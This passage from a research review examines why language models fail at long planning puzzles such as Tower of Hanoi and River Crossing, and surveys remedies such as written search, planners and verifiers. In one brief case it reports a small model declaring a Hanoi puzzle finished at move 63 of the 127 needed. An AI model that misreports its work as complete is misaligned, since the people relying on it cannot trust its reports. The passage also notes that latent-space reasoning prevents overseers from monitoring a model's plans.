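| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, moving only forwards | (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs and a boat for two |
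| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The main models were OpenAI's o3-mini and two versions each of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek, one with reasoning training or extended reasoning and one without. They made 25 attempts at each size and couldn't use tools. Claude and DeepSeek could generate up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

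On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. They did better than the other models on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size where accuracy reached zero, even though they usually had plenty of tokens left. The decline was clearest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted it as a limit on how far reasoning can scale.

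They also gave models algorithms for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without them. The Hanoi result is surprising, because the algorithm determines every move. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because that algorithm only tells the model to try possible moves and backtrack when they fail, so the model still has to do the search.

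### The objections

Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, so a model might fail because it runs out of output tokens. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, estimated that each move takes ten tokens. On that estimate, ten discs take about 10,000 tokens and 12 discs about 41,000, but 13 discs take about 82,000, which is over the output limit. Eight discs take about 2,550, so the limit doesn't explain why models failed at eight discs.

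Lawsen accepted this in a corrected version but argued that models choose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain unfinished lists of moves, but not illegal moves. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped all puzzles with more than 12 discs, and accuracy still collapsed.

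They also tested whether random sampling caused errors in long lists. When DeepSeek-R1 always chose the most likely token, its accuracy collapsed at eight discs, but with sampling it still solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles.

The objection to River Crossing was clearly right. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. The revised version leaves them out. But the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists.

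Lawsen also asked four models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although there were only a few trials. A program is the better answer if you just want the puzzle solved, but this one is a textbook example that a model could recall from training. Writing it therefore isn't evidence that the model can carry out a long plan itself.

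Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which otherwise supports Apple's argument, acknowledges that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. Failing at that size therefore can't prove that a model doesn't reason.

### What still failed in better tests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the current position. This removed the need for a long answer, but the model still struggled from around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four discs. They rarely broke the rules but often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

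The results on River Crossing were very different. When the researchers used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, but it did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested whether models failed at Tower of Hanoi because they lost track of the discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, made one move at a time and saw the new position after each move. They failed with fewer discs than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and often got stuck in loops.

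These models could see all their earlier moves, unlike GPT-5-Thinking on the 8-puzzle, so missing information can't explain the loops. Su and colleagues suggest that a model writing the whole list can reproduce a familiar solution from its training data, which is harder when it makes one move at a time. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

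### Why "complexity" is misleading

The River Crossing results show that a larger puzzle can be easier. With a boat for four, one actor and their agent can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no crossing breaks the safety rule. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings, but the model only has to repeat two trips. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the pairs have to split up, and only a few sequences are safe. A plan for five pairs in this boat is therefore much harder to find, even though it is much shorter.

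Tower of Hanoi can take many moves, but it requires no search if you know a simple method. You alternate between moving the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. In Apple's tests, models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that took about ten.

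Shojaee and colleagues suspect the gap exists because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online. They argue that search difficulty can't be the reason, since there are far more possible sequences of 255 Hanoi moves than of 11 crossings. But the Hanoi trick makes most of those sequences irrelevant. Familiarity and search difficulty could both explain the gap, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

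*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) breaks difficulty down further into how much of the state each move affects, how many actions are available and how quickly the solution grows. Fast growth in the solution can make accuracy appear to collapse at a threshold, even if a model has the same chance of getting every Hanoi move right.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
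|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model gets each move in Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, adding only four discs can cut its success rate from 73% to almost zero, because each disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A graph of success against the number of discs would look like a collapse even though accuracy per move stays the same. In Blocks World, solution length grows in proportion to the number of blocks, so success should decline more slowly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of Blocks World puzzles with four blocks, and its success rate didn't reach zero until there were 30.

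A constant risk of error per move doesn't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. With eight discs, its first error typically came around move 50. At that same risk per move, it would have failed nearly half of the five-disc puzzles, so its risk must have been higher with eight discs. Self-conditioning can't explain a higher risk of a first error. Models may reason less about each move when the list of moves is long, which would fit the drop in reasoning near the collapse.

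### Telling the explanations apart

Pattern matching, limited output and failures of execution can all produce a score of zero, but they predict different mistakes.

| Explanation | What the failures should look like | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Matching familiar patterns | More errors on unusual problems, even when they are no longer than familiar ones | Familiar names and practice on similar problems |
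| Limited output | Correct but unfinished lists | More tokens or shorter requests |
| Failure to execute | Illegal moves or wrong states well before the limit, even when the model has the method | Smaller steps and checks on the state |

*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a clear failure to execute. While solving Tower of Hanoi with seven discs, the small model Qwen3-4B broke the rules at move 23 by putting disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. It continued for about 40 more moves and, without having run out of space, marked the puzzle as finished at move 63. Solving it takes at least 127 moves.

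*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) provides the best test of this explanation. It gave models a strategy that determined each move without search, and asked for one move and the resulting position in each request. The models therefore didn't have to devise a plan, remember earlier moves or write a long list.

On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini made an error at most 8% of the time at any step, and most of its mistakes were wrong moves. On Checker Jumping, nearly all its errors came from a few steps. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got some of those steps wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but copied the board incorrectly, leaving out one checker from a long row of identical letters. GPT-5.2, running at low effort, tended to add a checker instead.

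Taking a vote among several answers doesn't help when most of them contain the same mistake. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13. Accuracy does collapse here, but seemingly in large part because the model miscounts letters. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent this, though they didn't test it. Different models also failed at different steps, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine where accuracy collapses.

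The models could also sometimes manage the hard steps. When Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini predict eight moves at a time from overlapping starting points and combined its answers, it solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 of each colour, which take 323 moves.

Pattern matching still plays a part, but how much depends on the model, since obfuscation hurt DeepSeek-R1's planning far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

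Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, still found abrupt drops in accuracy when they tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% past some level of difficulty. They interpret sudden drops as a sign of pattern matching and expect real reasoning to decline gradually. But they also give the formula for accuracy when every move has the same risk of error, and it predicts a sudden drop in Tower of Hanoi whether or not the model is reasoning.

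Their definition of a threshold is also too loose, because it is the point where accuracy falls fastest, and even a gentle decline has such a point. They didn't raise the token limit for harder puzzles, so the limit could again explain some of the failures.

The limits also change quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 6.0% of the logic puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) with extended reasoning, and its successor, Opus 4.6, solved 27.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld tasks, which went far beyond the 30 blocks at which DeepSeek-R1's accuracy had collapsed in Apple's version.

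Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts Apple's claim with later successes in mathematics, including a famous open problem that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026. That solution is strong evidence against the broader conclusion Apple's researchers suggested, that models like these may face fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning. It is little evidence of how well they execute long procedures, because solving such a problem doesn't require listing a thousand moves without error.

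## What written reasoning, solvers and added memory repair

One way to find out why a model fails is to do part of the work for it and see whether its score improves. If telling the model the current state makes it succeed, tracking that state was the bottleneck. Most remedies for poor planning work as experiments of this kind, although many supply several missing parts at once.

### Perfect help with one skill at a time

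*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) separates the parts by building three games in which a program can compute the best move at any point. In ListWorld, an agent removes items from a list, working from left to right, until the list matches a target. To turn 4, 7, 2, 9, 5 into 4, 2, 5, it first removes the 7 at position 1 (counting from 0). The 9 then moves from position 3 to position 2. An agent that still looks for the 9 at position 3 removes the 5 by mistake and can't recover.

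The program could give three kinds of help before each move. Planning help described a small next task that needed no lookahead and led to an optimal action. State help summarised the current situation. History pruning deleted all earlier turns and left only that summary, so it was always combined with state help.

The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote some reasoning before each action, but their long-reasoning mode was off.

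| Game | What the agent does | Help that made the most difference | Help that did little or made things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListWorld | Removes items from a list | History pruning | Planning did little |
| TreeWorld | Searches a tree by asking for one node's children at a time | State tracking | |
| GridWorld | Crosses a grid while avoiding holes | Planning | State tracking did little, and pruning lowered scores |

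So the models had no single bottleneck, and their bottlenecks varied with model size, even after Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models harder games to make success rates comparable. Planning help benefited models of every size about equally, while state help benefited larger models more. Pruning the history helped the 4B and 8B models but hurt the 14B and 32B models, which could apparently use it.

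The help came as text in the prompt, so a model still had to apply it correctly. That may be why help with planning made so little difference in ListWorld, where an agent that knows which item to remove must still work out the item's position. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that a model already had the skill.

Perfect help with one skill also does not make the models reliable. In some long games, the unaided models almost never succeeded even though more than 60% of their actions were optimal.

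### Writing out the search

Writing out a search moves lookahead from the forward pass into the text. The model can try a step, record the result and go back if it reaches a dead end. A wrong first guess then uses some extra tokens but doesn't ruin the plan.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on the arithmetic game Countdown in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. To make 34 from 2, 3, 5 and 8, you can multiply 8 by 5 and subtract 2 × 3. A model that writes only the solution has to start with 8 × 5, while a model that searches might first write 8 + 5 = 13, find that 13, 2 and 3 can't make 34, and return to the original numbers.

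The researchers trained two models with 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 problems. They trained one only on correct solutions. They trained the other on the full text of searches by 12 simple strategies, including dead ends, and only 57% of those searches succeeded. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51% of problems, while the model trained on correct solutions solved 26%, even though its training data contained far more correct solutions. The model trained on searches also wrote much more text, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

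In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of places to explore and picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance so far and the estimated distance to the goal. The training text recorded every place A\* added to the list or explored, with both distances, followed by the shortest plan.

Including a record of the search made the text 10 to 100 times longer but made mazes much easier to learn. With limited training data, a 15-million-parameter model that wrote out its search beat a 175-million-parameter model that wrote only the plan. With enough data, the plan-only models caught up with the weakest searching model, so written search wasn't necessary for these mazes.

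The searching models reproduced records thousands of tokens long without one wrong token on more than 90% of test mazes. For a 2,000-token record, that success rate implies at most about one error per 19,000 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long outputs are bound to fail.

Lehnert and colleagues then had a model generate several searches for each training problem and retrained it on those that found a shortest plan in fewer tokens. The resulting model, Searchformer, optimally solved 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, using up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original A\* program.

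A written-out search can still be too long for a model's context. In Countdown, going from four numbers to five can produce searches of 60,000 tokens, but Gandhi and colleagues' models had a context limit of only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that Gandhi and colleagues kept the text short by guiding the search with rules of thumb, which made it somewhat less successful. Each model also learned only one kind of problem, so these results don't show that a model can search under new rules given in its prompt.

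### Learning to write the state correctly

A written search is useful only if its states are correct. Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2023 that prompting GPT-4 to write out each state and precondition hardly improved its plans. Verma, La and colleagues instead trained models to write these out in *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025).

In the first phase, the models learned from correct and faulty plans with explanations of why each action was or wasn't possible. In the second, they wrote their own plans as a series of states and actions, and VAL checked every step. The models then trained on this feedback for up to 15 rounds. They received no feedback during the final test. The table shows the percentage of valid plans on 100 problems from each domain.

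| Model and training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B, first phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B, both phases, told only whether steps were valid | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B, both phases, told what was wrong | 94% | 64% | 79% |
| GPT-4, no extra training | 35% | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-4, both phases, told what was wrong | 91% | 59% | 78% |

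An eight-billion-parameter model could produce valid plans for most of these problems once it had learned to write the intermediate states. Poor state tracking seems to have caused much of the original failure. But Verma and colleagues didn't compare this with training on the same number of plans without the states, so some of the gain may come from exposure to the domains.

Llama still depended on familiar names after the training. It scored 30 points lower on the obfuscated version of Blocksworld, although the precondition checks are identical. The problems also left out conditional effects, so we can learn little from the results about the side effects that models miss in kitchens.

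State tracking that is accurate on short problems may also fail on longer ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proved that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to follow an object through a series of moves by writing down each position. The length it can handle depends on the type of move. If every move rotates the objects around a circle, only one rotation takes position 2 to position 4, and the model can handle sequences much longer than those it trained on. If any permutation is allowed, 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects take position 2 to position 4. This ambiguity spreads the model's attention over irrelevant moves, and the method works only up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

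Training the model on its own written solutions can extend that range. In each round, it learns from its solutions to problems of one length and becomes able to solve problems twice as long. Starting from length 4, eight rounds would reach length 1,024.

### Rewarding the right answer

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied when rewarding correct final answers teaches a model to reason step by step. In its task, a prompt lists the links of two separate chains and gives a starting node. The model can write any number of nodes before it reaches the end of a chain, and it is rewarded if that chain contains the starting node.

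A simplified one-layer transformer provably learns to follow the links of a chain one by one if enough training examples start near the chain's end. If every example starts far from the end, the model barely changes unless it is trained for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

Rewards teach an untrained model more on short chains than on long ones. Suppose the model follows the right link 60% of the time. It has a 22% chance of getting three steps in a row right, but only about one chance in 4.5 million of getting 30 right. On a long chain, it will usually have jumped around so much that it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. On short chains, correct steps often lead directly to a reward, and what the model learns about following links carries over to longer chains.

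The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations that it had to solve in the right order and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on easier problems worked far better than training only on problems at the test's difficulty level, but training only on very easy problems also failed. This fits the results on star graphs, where training on a mixture of depths helped models learn lookahead.

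The proof assumes that the model already has a slight bias towards following links forwards, so rewards strengthen a weak skill instead of creating one. Rewards also don't guarantee efficient reasoning. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that a model could earn nearly the full reward even if it wandered back and forth any number of times, though training in their setting favoured the direct route.

### Handing the search to a planner

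A classical planner can take over the search and the state tracking. The language model then only has to translate the problem into PDDL and the finished plan back into English.

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tried this with GPT-4 on 20 problems from each of seven domains. A person wrote the PDDL rules for each domain in advance. GPT-4 translated the starting state and the goal, and the planner had 200 seconds to find a plan. The prompt included one solved example in both conditions. The table shows the percentage of problems with a valid plan.

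| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mix cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (move objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Storage (move crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (build structures from blocks) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (replace flat tyres) | 15% | 90% |

GPT-4 could describe many problems that it couldn't solve, but without an example translation, even the version with the planner solved no problems in any domain. In one Blocksworld translation, GPT-4 wrote "empty" where the rules used "arm-empty", and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. A planner can't correct such mistakes, because its guarantee covers only the problem in the file. If the translation leaves out part of the goal, the planner may return a valid plan for the wrong task.

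In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also automated writing the rules. A language model writes the complete PDDL description and a planner tries to solve it. Other copies of the model then use the error messages to repair the description, up to four times. When the researchers limited the system to a set of specialised repair agents, it most often chose the one for PDDL syntax.

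They later added tests of newer models. The first four rows below come from PlanBench, and the last three from Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of everyday scheduling problems.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
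| Obfuscated Logistics | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Calendar scheduling | 83% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| Meeting planning | 85% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| Trip planning | 5% | 3% | 98% | 98% |

With the planner, GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the PlanBench problems it had failed alone, so it could evidently describe them well enough for the planner to solve. Gemini 3 Flash failed almost none on its own, which left the planner little to fix. The gap between the two models without the planner may be partly due to how much reasoning each wrote out, which the comparison doesn't control for.

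The planner made no difference to GPT-5.4's poor score on trip planning. La Malfa and colleagues found that the benchmark counts a travel day towards the stay in both cities, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the city of departure. If GPT-5.4 made the same mistake, the planner would have solved a misread version of the problem.

On Sokoban puzzles with corridors 90 to 100 squares long, the pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%. When a model can already solve a problem, translating it mainly adds another chance to make a mistake.

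The smaller differences in the main table mean little because the judge, GPT-5-mini, was inconsistent. When it judged the same set of answers three times, the success rate varied by as much as 12 percentage points.

### Sending plans back for correction

A verifier does less of the work than a planner, since the language model still has to come up with the plan. In the LLM-Modulo framework, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model suggests a plan and outside checkers test it. If the checkers reject the plan, the model uses their criticism to try again, until they accept a plan or it runs out of attempts. If the checkers are sound and have the right rules, they won't accept an invalid plan, even if the model can't judge its own work.

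But the loop can still end without a plan. In Stechly and colleagues' test, a sound verifier raised GPT-4's score on Mystery Blocksworld only from 4 to at most 10 out of 100. If each attempt at each problem had an independent 4% chance of success, GPT-4 would have solved about 46 in the 15 rounds allowed. It evidently kept failing at the same problems, and a verifier can only reject wrong plans.

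Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) also object in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that such systems need careful design and repeated prompting, which take a lot of computation and development work. Verma and colleagues suggest combining the loop with their training, since a model that writes better plans should need fewer corrections.

### Networks that carry a state forward

All these remedies move work into text or other programs. Another option is to change the network so that it can update a state internally as it reads. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, do this with a recurrent layer whose state is a table of numbers, *H*. For each token *t*, the layer computes

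*Z*<sub>t</sub> = tanh(*H*<sub>t−1</sub>*W* + *k*<sub>t</sub>*v*<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>)

*H*<sub>t</sub> = *f*<sub>t</sub>*H*<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − *f*<sub>t</sub>)*Z*<sub>t</sub>

The first line mixes the old state, using learned weights *W*, with new information from the token, *k*<sub>t</sub>*v*<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. In the second line, *f*<sub>t</sub> is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to keep.

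Such a layer can provably represent every regular language, so it can track five cups, but the experiment used only three. After training on sequences of 128 permutations, the new layer and GRU, an older recurrent design, were both at least 99.5% accurate on sequences of up to 512. Gated DeltaProduct, a recurrent layer without the tanh step, can also track three cups in theory, but it became less accurate beyond 256. These results are good evidence that the method works at longer lengths. However, the three-cup problem splits into counting problems, so the experiment doesn't test the problem that separates these networks from transformers in theory.

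The layer is slower to train because its tanh step prevents it from combining neighbouring swaps in parallel, so it has to process the tokens in order. Training speed for a model built entirely from these layers fell by two thirds as the text grew from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend using only a few of these layers. Replacing one layer with this type in a seven-billion-parameter model that mixed attention with Gated DeltaNet layers improved the model's predictions and slowed training by no more than 6%.

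Better state tracking doesn't necessarily enable a model to plan ahead. On BabiLong, which hides short reasoning problems in long texts, a model that combined the new layers with attention correctly answered 14% of questions that required two facts, compared with 2% for a transformer. On questions about finding a path, all six models tested scored between 8% and 10%.

Looped transformers, which repeat the same layers before producing a token, can also solve problems outside TC⁰. But the repetitions have to run one after another, and training may still not find a method that works on long sequences.

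A model can also reason in continuous activations, by feeding its final vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Shibo Hao and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). The method did better than written reasoning on an artificial logic task that involved searching a graph, but worse on school maths problems. Training is also slower because each vector depends on the one before, whereas with written reasoning, teacher forcing lets the hardware process all the steps of a training example at once. People can't read the vectors, so they lose the chance to monitor a model's plans by reading its reasoning.
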